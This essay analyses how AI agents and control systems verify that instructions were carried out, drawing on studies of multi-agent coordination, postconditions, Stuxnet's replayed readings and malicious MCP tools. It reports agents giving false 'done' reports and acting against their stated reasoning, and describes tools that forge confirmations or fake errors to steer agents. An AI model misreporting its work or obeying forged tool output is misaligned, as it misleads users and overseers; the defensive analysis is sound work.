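*Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (El-Shafy et al., 2018) examined 387 spoken orders given during 89 emergency treatments of injured children. Nearly all of the orders were audible, but only about a third were addressed to a particular person, and 101 (26%) got a full closed-loop exchange. At any given moment, an unfinished order that had received this exchange was about 3.6 times as likely to be completed as one that had not (hazard ratio 3.6, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3).

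The study doesn't prove that the exchange made the team faster. Orders weren't assigned at random, and a nurse who is free to answer is also free to start. Leaders may also have given urgent orders more carefully. But an order shouted at a whole room can leave everyone thinking someone else will do it. Naming one person and having them repeat the order removes that doubt. An agent that posts "someone please restock the fridge" in a staff channel can cause the same confusion.

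Control engineers would call a loop closed only when news of the result comes back, so the medical term promises more than a read-back delivers. Suppose an executor receives an instruction 98% of the time, understands a received instruction 95% of the time, and completes an understood one 90% of the time. The chance of completion is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.84.

A correct read-back removes the doubt about the first two factors and raises the agent's probability to 0.90. The remaining 10% doubt lasts until someone observes the work. A read-back also doesn't show whether the order was sensible. The supplier could have repeated "120 eggs" correctly even though the café had no stove. If the executor repeats the purpose as well ("120 eggs, to be fried in the café"), others have a chance to notice the mistake.

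### Robots with and without a success detector

A robot can miss an object when it closes its gripper, and the program that plans its tasks may not detect the failure. Two systems from 2022 show how researchers first dealt with this problem when they used language models as planners.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that uses two models to choose a robot's next step. A language model rates how useful each of the robot's skills would be for the request, and a second model estimates from the camera image how likely each skill is to succeed. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product. It then adds that step, such as "pick up the sponge", to the text of the plan, whether or not the robot has the sponge, and chooses again. The camera image still affects the next choice, so the system isn't wholly open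 loop, but the language model gets no report that a step failed. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence for 84% of 101 requests and completed 74%.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gave the planner the results of its instructions as text. After each step, a *success detector*, a model that judges from images whether a skill worked, adds the result to the text, and the planner can try again if the skill failed. In kitchen tests that included people deliberately disturbing the robot, SayCan completed about 31% of tasks. Adding a success detector raised this to about 49%, and also adding descriptions of the objects in view raised it to about 60%.

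A success detector also makes errors. Its *detection rate* is the share of failures it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of successes it flags. For example, a robot might follow a five-step plan in which each attempt at a step works 80% of the time. Its detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, which are invented but plausible figures. The robot retries a step once after an alarm, and repeating a finished step does no harm.

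| Result of one step | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Works at the first attempt | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| Fails, the detector flags it, and the retry works | 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 | 0.144 |
| Step done after at most one retry | sum | 0.944 |

Without feedback, the probability that all five steps work is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. With the detector, it is 0.944⁵, or 0.75. The second figure assumes that false alarms only cause a delay. If a retry after a false alarm starts the step over with an 80% chance of success, the probability falls to 0.72. The result would be worse for a robot that pours a drink.

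How much to trust an alarm depends on how often the robot fails. In the example, 22% of attempts set off the alarm, and 82% of those alarms are real. If the robot succeeded 99% of the time, only 15% of the same detector's alarms would be real. More reliable robots therefore need detectors with much lower false-alarm rates.

Newer systems let users set the false-alarm rate. SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) monitors robots driven by *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It computes a failure score at every moment from the model's internal activity, even on tasks that were absent from its training. The researchers set the alarm threshold with *conformal prediction*. They collect scores from successful runs and choose a threshold that only, say, 5% of such runs would cross. If new runs resemble those the researchers collected,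 about 5% of successful ones will raise a false alarm. A change of lighting or a new kitchen can break that assumption. The method also doesn't guarantee how many failures will be caught. A detector that gives failures and successes the same scores would still have a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would catch only 5% of failures.

### Coordinating agents and their subordinates

Large jobs in software now often go to one coordinating agent that divides the work among others. In Andon Labs' shops, for example, a lead agent has sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026). This saves space in the coordinator's record. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (Anthropic, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, 2025).

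Much of the evidence is lost when a subordinate agent reports back to a coordinator. The subordinate might run 40 tests, skip two that wouldn't start, and report "tests pass". The coordinator never receives the output that mentioned the skipped tests. It is worse off than a judge reading the full transcript, because the summary may omit even a mistake that is plain in the subordinate's record. If the subordinate makes a false final claim, as single agents did in Advani's customer-service runs, that claim becomes the coordinator's observation of the world. If the coordinator then summarises the work for a user, the skipped tests could be left out of either summary.

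Putting another agent in charge doesn't help much if it has the same weaknesses. In the second phase of the shop experiment reported in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius had to report to a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic attributes the agents' shared blind spots to their use of the same underlying model. On some nights the two exchanged messages for hours, each confirming the other's "ultimate final achievement". A message in that exchange could reach the right agent promptly and be fully acknowledged without containing any observation of the shop.

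Required checks helped more. Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, and its quotes became more realistic, with higher prices and longer delivery times. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes, but it also gave the agent better tools and newer models during the same phase, so it is unclear how much the checks alone contributed.

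Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure in teams of AI agents by reading records of their runs, then used a language model to label the failures in more than 1,600 records from seven systems. In the revised version of their paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 23.5% of the failures were in task verification.

| Verification failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
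| The team checks wrongly | 9.1% |
| The team doesn't check, or checks only part | 8.2% |
| The team stops too early | 6.2% |

In one example, a team of agents wrote a chess program, and the checking agent confirmed that the code compiled but didn't test it against the rules of chess. Wrong checks were slightly more common than missing ones, so adding a reviewer isn't enough unless the reviewer tests the right postcondition. In another 13.2% of failures, an agent's action didn't match its stated reasoning, which is how a subordinate can end up reporting what it intended to do rather than what it did. Agents withheld information in less than 1% of failures. These percentages are shares of the failures found, not of runs, and the systems used models that are now old.

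Recent proposals call for deciding how to check the work before it begins. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends that an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome, and otherwise keep dividing it until each piece can be tested. "Improve the shop's website" would become smaller tasks such as "make every product page load and show the price in the stock list". The paper proposes a design but doesn't measure its benefit. Some tasks are also hard to divide this way, because every page can load while the site as a whole remains confusing.

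### Five reports of "done"

Suppose a coordinator receives five reports of "done", and each such report is right 90% of the time. That is close to the 88% estimated earlier for the claims of airline and retail agents. If the errors are independent, all five are right with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

A coordinator that tells its user "everything is done" is then wrong 41% of the time, although it has passed on what it received.

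Subordinates' errors often have a common cause. The coordinator may have named the wrong database in all five instructions, so that every subordinate updated a test copy and truthfully reported success. Subordinates that run on the same model may also misread an instruction in the same way, a risk that Anthropic raises for the wider economy. For example, if a shared mistake spoils all five jobs 6% of the time and each report is right 90% of the time overall, the separate error rate in the remaining cases must be about 4.3%, because 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.043 ≈ 0.10.

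| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All five reports right | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| All five reports wrong | 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| Average number of wrong reports | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five right, after checking one and finding it right | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Another given report wrong, after checking one and finding it wrong | 0.10 | 0.62 |

When errors are shared rather than independent, the average number of errors stays the same, but a perfect result is more likely and a total failure is thousands of times more likely. A single check is also more informative, because a coordinator that finds one wrong report should suspect all of them and look first at the instruction it sent. If the errors were independent, it would learn nothing about the other reports.

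Second opinions are less useful for the same reason. The first agent is wrong on 10% of these jobs. If a second agent reviews them and its errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. With the overlap in errors assumed here, both are wrong on about 6%, so the reviewer catches less than half of the first agent's mistakes.

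## Choosing what to check, when, and by what route

A coordinator that can't rely on a report of "done" can check the state of the world directly, but it can't check everything. It has to choose which fact to test, how and when. That choice is easier if the coordinator knows which stage its evidence shows the instruction has reached.

### Levels of acknowledgement

Spacecraft controllers can't go and look at the equipment they command. When they tell a spacecraft to switch on a heater that keeps its battery from freezing, for example, they depend on the reports the spacecraft sends back. ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2016) defines these reports. ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and European industry.

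| Level | How the controllers would know | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Their own log | The command gets lost or damaged on the way |
| Received | No report of success, only a failure report if, say, the command is damaged or its destination isn't ready | The unit that should carry it out rejects it |
| Accepted | Acceptance report, after checks such as whether the service is available | A condition for starting isn't met |
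| Started | Start report, after the preconditions pass | A later step fails |
| Finished | Completion report, after the declared postconditions pass | The postconditions don't cover the fault |
| Effect present | A measurement of the heater's current | The heater is too weak, or it is the wrong heater |
| Purpose served | The battery's temperature over the next few hours | The battery fails for some other reason |

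The last report on a command is that it has completed, which means that the software has checked every postcondition its designers declared for that command. According to the standard, this "does not necessarily mean that the request execution is successful". If the designers declared no postconditions, the spacecraft reports completion as long as no step failed. If they declared only that the switching signal had been sent, the report would have the same flaw as the valve lamp at Three Mile Island, which showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

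Each command carries four flags that controllers set to request reports of successful acceptance, start, progress and completion. The spacecraft reports failures at these stages regardless of how the flags are set. A command lost in transit produces no report, so when the success reports are switched off, controllers who receive nothing cannot tell whether the command worked or never arrived.

A report that a spacecraft has completed a command makes the earlier reports of receipt, acceptance and start unnecessary, since all three must have happened. The earlier reports are useful when the completion report doesn't come. If controllers have an acceptance report, they know the command arrived and that resending it could start the action twice. Likewise, an agent whose tool has returned "accepted" but hasn't confirmed completion could repeat the action by resending the instruction.

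The details of request verification may change, as a draft revision from ECSS (2024) lists it among the main changes. *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization*, a European Space Agency talk by Bourdoux, Mevi and Peña Hidalgo (2025), still called the update upcoming.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), a paper about computer networks by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, gives the general reason for testing the last levels. Its example is a program that copies a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. Disk A may return wrong data. The software on either machine may make a mistake while copying, or a memory chip may flip a bit. The network may lose or alter a packet, a small piece of the data. Either computer may crash halfway.

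The proposed remedy covers all of these dangers, whereas a perfectly reliable network would remove only one. Computer B reads the finished file back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes. B sends the checksum to A, which compares it with the one stored alongside the original and repeats the transfer if they differ. B has to read from the disk because a checksum of the copy in its memory would miss a fault in writing to the disk.

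"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" argues that only the programs at the two ends know what a correct result is, so only they can check it completely. In one case it describes, programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trusted a network that checked every packet on every hop. But one of the machines relaying the packets occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no check applied. This gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

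Checks along the way can still save time. Suppose a file takes 1,000 packets and the network spoils one packet in 1,000. The whole file arrives intact with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so A has to send it 2.7 times on average. If the network resends individual packets, that average falls to about one. The final comparison is still necessary, because no other check can justify saying that the file was copied.

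Saltzer, Reed and Clark apply the same reasoning to acknowledgements. An early network sent an acknowledgement when it had delivered a message to the other computer, but this was of little use for finding out whether that computer had acted on the message. For a language-model agent, one end is the user's request and the other is the refund, file or valve that the user cares about.

### Writing a postcondition

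It is best for an agent to write the postcondition before it acts, so that it can't fit the test to the reply. For example, an agent that has to refund $40 for order 1182 would first write that the order must show a $40 refund afterwards.

| Test | A failure that would still pass |
|---|---|
| A refund exists for order 1182 | The only refund is last month's, for a different item |
| A refund dated after the request exists | Its amount is $4 |
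| A refund of $40 dated after the request exists | A retry has created a second one |
| Exactly one such refund exists | It is waiting for a manager's approval |
| Exactly one such refund exists, with the status "paid out" | The customer wanted a replacement, not a refund |

Checking only that something exists is a weak test because an old record, an empty file or a wrong value can pass it. Once the agent has fetched the record, it can also check the amount, date, count and status with almost no extra work. A longer test of the refund wouldn't fix the problem in the last row, because the fault is in what the agent set out to do.

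To check some postconditions, an agent needs a record of the state before it acted. In the earlier example of the shared price file, the agent can test that the old prices are unchanged only if it kept a copy of them.

A test can also be too strict. If a database stores "7 October" as "2026-10-07", comparing the exact text would raise a false alarm every time, so the test should compare the dates instead.

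### Reading by another route

A check that shares a fault with the action will pass even when the action fails. An agent connected to the test database by mistake can write a row, read it back and find it correct. Or suppose a tool stores amounts in cents while the payment provider reads them as dollars. The tool writes 4,000, reads back 4,000 and shows the agent "$40", but the provider pays out $4,000. Reading the amount from the provider's ledger would expose the error.

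The ECSS (2025) standard on spacecraft operability contains requirements of this kind. Controllers must be able to determine the spacecraft's state without relying on the command history. Status information must come from measuring the operating unit directly instead of from secondary effects, which is particularly essential for switches, according to a note. For mission-critical functions, the standard requires at least two independently obtained measurements. A lamp wired to a solenoid would not meet these requirements as an indicator of a valve's position.

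The route used to check an action must also still work after the action. ECSS requires that controllers can observe a command's effect whenever the command can succeed. If a command switches off the unit that sends ordinary telemetry, its confirmation must come by another route. The agent Ash lost its only route for confirmation when it reset its own email access.

Agents can rarely get a completely independent check, and they often don't need one. Reading a file back through the same tool still catches a full disk or a misspelled folder. A check is adequate if the likely faults would show up on the route the agent uses.

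### When one check pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that the action failed and *d* the share of failures that the check detects. Let *H* be the harm avoided by finding a failure now instead of later. The check costs *c*, and it raises a false alarm after a share *f* of successes, each of which costs *a* to sort out. On average the check pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *a*.

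Suppose 5% of instructions fail, a check costs $0.50 and detects 90% of failures, and 2% of successful instructions trigger a false alarm that costs $5. Including false alarms, each check costs an average of 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 5, or about $0.60. If an undetected failure does $200 of avoidable harm, the check prevents $9 of harm on average, well above its cost. If the harm is $10, the check prevents only $0.45 on average and doesn't pay for itself. The check breaks even when the avoidable harm is about $13.

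*H* is easy to overestimate because it includes only the extra cost of finding an error late, such as a lost customer or further invoices based on a wrong one. If a wrong invoice takes $30 of work to correct whenever someone finds it, that $30 is not part of *H*, because the check doesn't avoid it.

The failure rate is often unknown, but a rough estimate is enough when the harm is large. If a failure would do $200 of harm, the check is worth its cost at any failure rate above about 0.33%, compared with 6.6% for $10 of harm. An agent can estimate the rate by checking a sample of its actions, including actions that wouldn't be worth checking otherwise. Average harm is the wrong guide when the user couldn't bear the harm even once.

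The detection rate depends as much on which postcondition is checked as on the tool that reads it. If 60% of failed refunds leave no record and 40% leave a wrong one, checking only that a record exists can detect at most 60% of the failures. With $200 at stake, raising detection from 60% to 90% is worth another $3 per action.

The same rule applies to a second check. After one check has passed, the chance of failure in the example falls from 5% to about 0.53%. If a failure does $200 of harm, a second check with the same figures, and with errors independent of the first check's, would save about $0.96 and cost $0.60. A second check that reads the same record by the same route will mostly miss what the first one missed, so it will save close to nothing.

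### Checking before the step that depends on it

Suppose an agent prepares 400 invoices and then emails them. Before sending, it can fix a wrong price by rerunning the job, but once 400 customers have the wrong bill, it can't recall the emails. *H* therefore jumps when the agent sends them, and the best time to check is immediately before. That one check covers all the earlier steps, and it catches changes others have made since those steps, which a check straight after each step would miss. Checking before retrying a payment likewise prevents duplicates, which are hard to reverse.

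Spacecraft designers build in a pause by splitting critical operations into separate commands. For mission-critical functions, such as firing an explosive bolt, ECSS requires at least two commands, one to arm or enable the device and one to execute. Controllers who load critical data into the spacecraft must use a separate command to activate it, so that they can verify the data before it is used. A software tool can offer the same separation by saving an email as a draft, or by showing which records a deletion would remove before it removes them.

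When every step can be repeated, the main consideration in deciding when to check is how much work an undetected failure would spoil. For example, a task might have ten steps, each of which works 95% of the time and depends on the one before. If the agent checks after every *k* steps and repeats those *k* steps whenever the check fails, it needs on average 10/0.95*ᵏ* steps, with one check for every *k* steps. The last column assumes that a step costs $1, a check costs $0.50, and checks make no errors.

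| Check after | Steps run | Checks run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10.5 | 10.5 | $15.79 |
| Every 2 steps | 11.1 | 5.5 | $13.85 |
| Every 5 steps | 12.9 | 2.6 | $14.22 |
| All 10 steps | 16.7 | 1.7 | $17.54 |

Checking every two steps takes the least work here, and checking every five takes only slightly more. Checking only at the end takes the most, because a failure in the second step spoils the eight that follow. Resending single packets in the file-transfer example saves work for the same reason. The agent still needs to check before an irreversible step, however many checks it has already made.

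### Edits that land in the wrong place

Some failures are easiest to stop before the action takes effect. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested this with edits to program files. A coding agent reads a file, decides on an edit and then tells a tool where to make it, but the file may have changed since the agent read it.

An edit can specify the lines to replace by number, as in "replace lines 40 to 52". If someone has since added a line near the top of the file, the old lines 40 to 52 are now lines 41 to 53. The tool wrongly overwrites the old line 39, leaves the old line 52 in place, and reports success. An edit can instead quote the text to replace. If that text is no longer there, the tool returns an error.

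Althoubi defined the correct result for each of 640 edits to 224 Python files in advance, so that a wrong result could not be dismissed as a difference of opinion. The table shows what happened after indentation changed or lines shifted.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct | Refused | Wrong, without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
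| Quoted text, approximate match | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

The 99.1% figure comes from a shift of one line. Naming the function to replace was safer, but 12.7% of such edits replaced a different function with the same name, even in an unchanged file. The figure for exact matching was zero partly because the tool had to refuse an edit if the text occurred more than once. When the tool used the first match instead, 2.0% of edits went wrong without an error.

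Approximate matching seems to be the best compromise for edits that change a single place. When an edit changes several places at once, each quotation is shorter, and 39.3% of these edits went wrong with no error reported. Althoubi's tool accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one unreported error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of the single-place edits in shifted or reindented files, compared with 98% for approximate matching.

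Per 1,000 such edits, the cautious tool avoids about 23 wrong ones but refuses about 470 that approximate matching would have got right, or roughly 20 correct edits refused for each error avoided. After a refusal, an agent can usually read the file again and resend the edit, which takes seconds. An unnoticed error in a program can take hours to find, so the cautious tool seems the better choice for most code.

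Althoubi also tested checks on commands typed to the operating system. Checking the syntax and whether the named program exists gave no false alarms. It caught half of the invalid commands, because two of the four equally large groups of errors were of these kinds. The operating system would normally have rejected such commands itself, so the check saves little. Adding a check of each command's options raised detection to 95.8%, with false alarms on 7.0% of valid commands in the better version. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, only about 22% of the alarms would be for invalid commands.

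The errors in both tests were artificial. A real model produced only 42 of the commands and 9 of the edits, all valid, so the study doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes. This kind of check also tests only whether the agent can carry out the action as written, so it will pass a well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder.

### Reading after writing as an enforced rule

Agents often skip the check even when they have a tool for it, but a developer can make it compulsory. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The model first writes a plan, and a separate program tests it against a set of formal rules before the agent uses any tool. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. When the task ends, the monitor looks for required steps that are still missing.

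One rule concerns files. For every write *w* there must be a read *r* such that

*w* ≺ *r* and path(*r*) = path(*w*),

where ≺ means "happens before". The rule requires a later read of the same file, but not that the contents match what the agent meant to write. An agent could read back a damaged file, take no notice and comply. It could also write a report, email it to a client and read it afterwards. A stronger rule would add that the contents of *r* equal those of *w*, and that *r* comes before any step that uses the file. The notation of He and colleagues can compare the result of one call with the input of another, so it could probably express this.

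The system was tested on 43 long tasks from Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, with 41 rules in all. Each model tried each task once.

| Model | Completed, no enforcement | Completed without breaking a rule, no enforcement | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

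With Soteria, no run broke a rule, but this is little evidence that the work got done, since an agent that did nothing would also break few rules. The highest completion rate with Soteria was 18.6%. Claude Opus completed 8 of the 43 tasks with enforcement and 13 without it.

He and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent also broke no rule, and Soteria scores highest on that measure with every model. Whether it is the right measure depends on the rule. It makes sense for a rule against deleting a production server without looking, because an agent that does so reaches a correct final state only by luck. It makes less sense for a rule that the agent must read back a file it has written, since the user has the correct file even if the agent skips that step. With so few tasks, a difference of five could also be partly due to chance.

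Gemini's runs suggest that it came to comply by writing far less rather than by reading more. Without enforcement it wrote 281 files and made 685 reads, while with Soteria it wrote 62 files and made 658 reads. It completed seven tasks with Soteria and six without. The study doesn't test the file rule separately from the plan and the other rules, so it doesn't show how much reading files back helps.

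Soteria did much better in simulated customer service, where the rules came from the company's own policy. Claude Opus completed 88.0% of airline tasks with Soteria and 64.0% without it. In retail, it completed 90.4% with Soteria and 53.5% without it. A rule such as "check that the passenger hasn't flown yet" is closely tied to the task, while reading a file back is useful only if the agent compares the contents with what it intended.

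### When no check is possible

An agent can't observe some effects, such as whether a posted letter arrived. It should record these results as "unknown", which the OK or FAILED line described earlier doesn't allow. A useful note gives the last stage that the evidence supports and what would show the outcome: "Refund requested Monday at 10:15, provider accepted it, payout not confirmed, statement due Thursday." The agent should tell the user the same thing, because "your refund is on its way" implies a success that it hasn't confirmed.

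While the agent does not know the result, it can prefer steps that someone can undo. It can reserve an amount on a card instead of charging it, or move files to an archive instead of deleting them. This lowers *H* directly, so a wrong belief does less harm.

Waiting helps only if a report may still arrive; otherwise it delays the work. A bank statement due on Thursday, for example, is worth waiting for. The re-check intervals worked out earlier give an idea of how often to check.

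The agent can also ask a person, which costs more. If the question takes $5 of somebody's time, and that person detects 95% of failures and raises no false alarms, then at a 5% failure rate asking is worthwhile once the avoidable harm from a failure exceeds about $105. This assumes the person can see something the agent can't. A customer can say whether the money has arrived, but a manager who reads the same "accepted" message as the agent adds no information.

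If nobody can find out the result, the agent has to compare the expected cost of going ahead with the cost of stopping. If an order has a 5% chance of failing and a failure would do $200 of harm, going ahead costs $10 on average. The agent should hold the order back if doing so costs only $4. If the same question comes up every week, the developer can change the action so that it leaves evidence, for instance by sending a letter by registered post.

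## Confirmations forged by an attacker

The checks described so far guard against accidents, but an attacker can send exactly the report that the agent expects. If the agent has only one response channel, an attacker who controls it can control what the agent believes about the result. If the attacker answers "done" whatever has happened, the agent learns nothing from the reply, just as the operators at Three Mile Island could not tell from the dark lamp whether the valve had closed.

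The agent usually doesn't know whether anyone controls the channel, which limits how sure it can be that an instruction worked. Suppose that in 1% of cases an attacker blocks the instruction and answers "done" anyway. In the other 99%, the instruction works 95% of the time and the channel always reports the outcome correctly. After reading "done", the agent can be about 98.9% sure (0.9405/0.9505) that the instruction worked. Asking ten more times doesn't change this figure, because the same attacker would answer "done" every time.

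### Blocking, replaying and inventing reports

Lecture slides by the control engineer Bruno Sinopoli separate attacks on a system's availability, such as cutting off its messages, from attacks on its integrity, such as replaying old data or injecting false data. The two kinds of attack produce different false beliefs.

| What the attacker does | What the agent receives | What the agent may wrongly believe |
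|---|---|---|
| Blocks the report | Nothing, or a display stuck on its last value | That all is well, if it takes silence as good news; that the action failed, if it expects a confirmation |
| Replays an old report | A message that was once true | That nothing has changed since, or that a new instruction has worked as the last one did |
| Invents a report | Whatever the attacker chooses | Either a false success or a false failure |

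Replaying recorded sensor readings requires little understanding of the system. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares it to intruders recording a security video and playing it back during a break-in. Inventing readings is harder. Mo and Sinopoli (2010) point out in *False data injection attacks in control systems* that abnormal readings usually set off a failure detector, so the attacker has to design the false ones carefully. In software, an attacker can sometimes forge a confirmation simply by returning "ok".

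Attackers can also invent failures. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes tools that return made-up error messages that present the attacker's instruction as the only way to make the call work. An agent that complies mistakes the harmful step for a way to fix the error.

### Stuxnet's loop of normal readings

Stuxnet was a malicious program that attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two separate attacks from Stuxnet's code and what is known about the plant.

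The earlier attack raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. The malware ran inside the industrial controllers, between the plant's own control program and its sensors and valves. It recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds and then played them back in a loop while it closed valves. The control program, the control-room screens and any automatic alarms received the recording as live data. The control program kept issuing commands, but they had no effect. The malware therefore controlled both the effect channel and the response channel.

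The loop alone was not enough, because separate pressure controllers would have opened valves to release the excess gas. Langner tentatively assumes that the malware falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the controllers read any pressure as normal. Other pressure sensors would also have revealed the problem, but they used the same products and logic, so the same method worked on them. More sensors of that kind would not have given the operators an independent check.

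The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. According to Langner, it did not also replay readings, though many accounts say it did. It suspended the control program, which normally refreshed the stored speed values, so any display that used them would have kept showing the speeds from before the attack. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen number would have looked normal. Staff in the centrifuge hall could still have heard the rotors slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

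How much damage Stuxnet did is unclear. Nobody has published the number of controllers it infected, and the plant's centrifuges were unreliable before it arrived. Langner argues that the attackers meant to wear the rotors out gradually, because sudden mass destruction would have given them away.

### A secret signal in the command

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against replayed readings. The controller adds a small, secret, random signal to each command and tests whether the measurements respond to it. Engineers call this signal a *physical watermark*.

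An ordinary failure detector compares each reading with a prediction. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains when this is enough to catch an attacker who replays recorded readings. In some systems, the controller's predictions drift away from the recording and the detector soon raises an alarm, but in others the predictions converge on the recording and the detector cannot detect the replay.

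A simple model shows what the secret signal adds. Let a controller measure a quantity *x* exactly and choose its command *u* from the latest reading alone. It then adds the secret signal *e*, with variance *s*, while natural disturbances *w* have variance *q*. The next value is

*x′* = *ax* + *u* + *e* + *w*.

The controller knows everything on the right except *w*, so it can subtract the rest from the next reading:

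*r* = *x′* − *ax* − *u* − *e*.

With genuine readings, *r* is just *w*, with variance *q*. Replayed readings contain the secret signal from the time of the recording, *e*₀, but the controller subtracts the current one. The command *u* cancels out, because the same readings lead to the same command. This leaves

*r* = *w*₀ + *e*₀ − *e*,

which has variance *q* + 2*s*. Without a secret signal, *s* is zero and replayed readings pass the test as easily as genuine ones.

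The signal also disturbs the quantity the controller is meant to hold steady, raising its variance by a fraction *s*/*q*. The table gives the results for *q* = 1, with the alarm set to give false alarms in 5% of tests.

| Variance of the secret signal | Increase in the variance of *x* | Replays caught with 1 reading | With 10 readings | With 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
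| 0.25 | 25% | 11% | 27% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 26% | 81% | Over 99.9% |

A weak signal can therefore catch most replays if the controller can wait for 100 readings. A plant that could suffer damage within ten readings would need the stronger signal, and its typical error would rise by about 41% instead of 12%. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice as a problem of finding the best trade-off between detection and control. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) notes that in standard designs the best rule for choosing *u* doesn't depend on the strength of the signal, so designers can add the signal without recalculating the rest of the controller.

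The defence works only while the signal stays secret. An attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the plant can calculate how the measurements should respond and report those values. Stuxnet's position between the control program and the valves would probably have given it access to such a signal, though it would still have needed the model. The test also can't recover the true readings, so after an alarm the operators know not to trust the screen but need another way to see the plant.

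### Tools that turn dishonest

Many software agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets third parties supply them. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) warns that a malicious tool can return false information to mislead the model or its user. Testing a tool before use doesn't rule this out, because the tool may behave well until the test is over.

*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) used tools that answered honestly for a set number of calls, then omitted or falsified information or pushed the agent beyond its task. The attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average. A defence that compared each reply with the tool's earlier, honest behaviour lowered this to 42.7%. Both figures include attacks that made the agent leak data, so they don't measure false confirmation alone.

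Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, studied tools that look harmless over three trial calls and do harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition. Their defence judges the final call in the light of the earlier ones. It gets a score of

100 − 2 × (% of harmful calls accepted) − 1.5 × (% of normal calls rejected),

or zero if that is negative. On cases similar to its training data, the best version accepted 4.2% of harmful calls, rejected 5.0% of normal ones and scored 84.2. On unfamiliar cases the score fell to 56.9, which would correspond to about 12% for each type of error if the two were equal. An agent can't count on such a defence against a kind of attack that its designers haven't seen.

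In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five leading agents more than 11,000 times with falsified tool outputs and found that resistance to one kind of attack often came with greater vulnerability to the other. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents relied on corrupted results from web search, subordinate agents and code execution even when they combined tools.

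Forged feedback can be worse than none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents could do worse when tools returned persistently misleading results than when they returned no evidence. Forged feedback may lead an agent to abandon a correct belief that it would have relied on if it had received no feedback.

### Who signs the receipt

A *digital signature* is a number that someone calculates from a message and a secret key. Others can use a matching key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. How much a signature helps an agent depends on who holds the secret key.

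*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the program that runs the tools holds the signing key. The program signs a receipt for every call and compares the model's statements with the receipts. On test responses with deliberately inserted errors, it caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that had never happened and 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing. This protects the user from the model's fabrications, but not from a tool that returns false results, because the program signs whatever the tool returns.

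Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving the call sign a receipt and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could then forge a receipt. A dishonest service still could, and an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. Whoever runs the log might also withhold some receipts. The owner can guard against that by downloading the whole log or querying several independent logs. Signing took less than half a millisecond, but Figuera measured only speed and size, and reports that no service had adopted the system.

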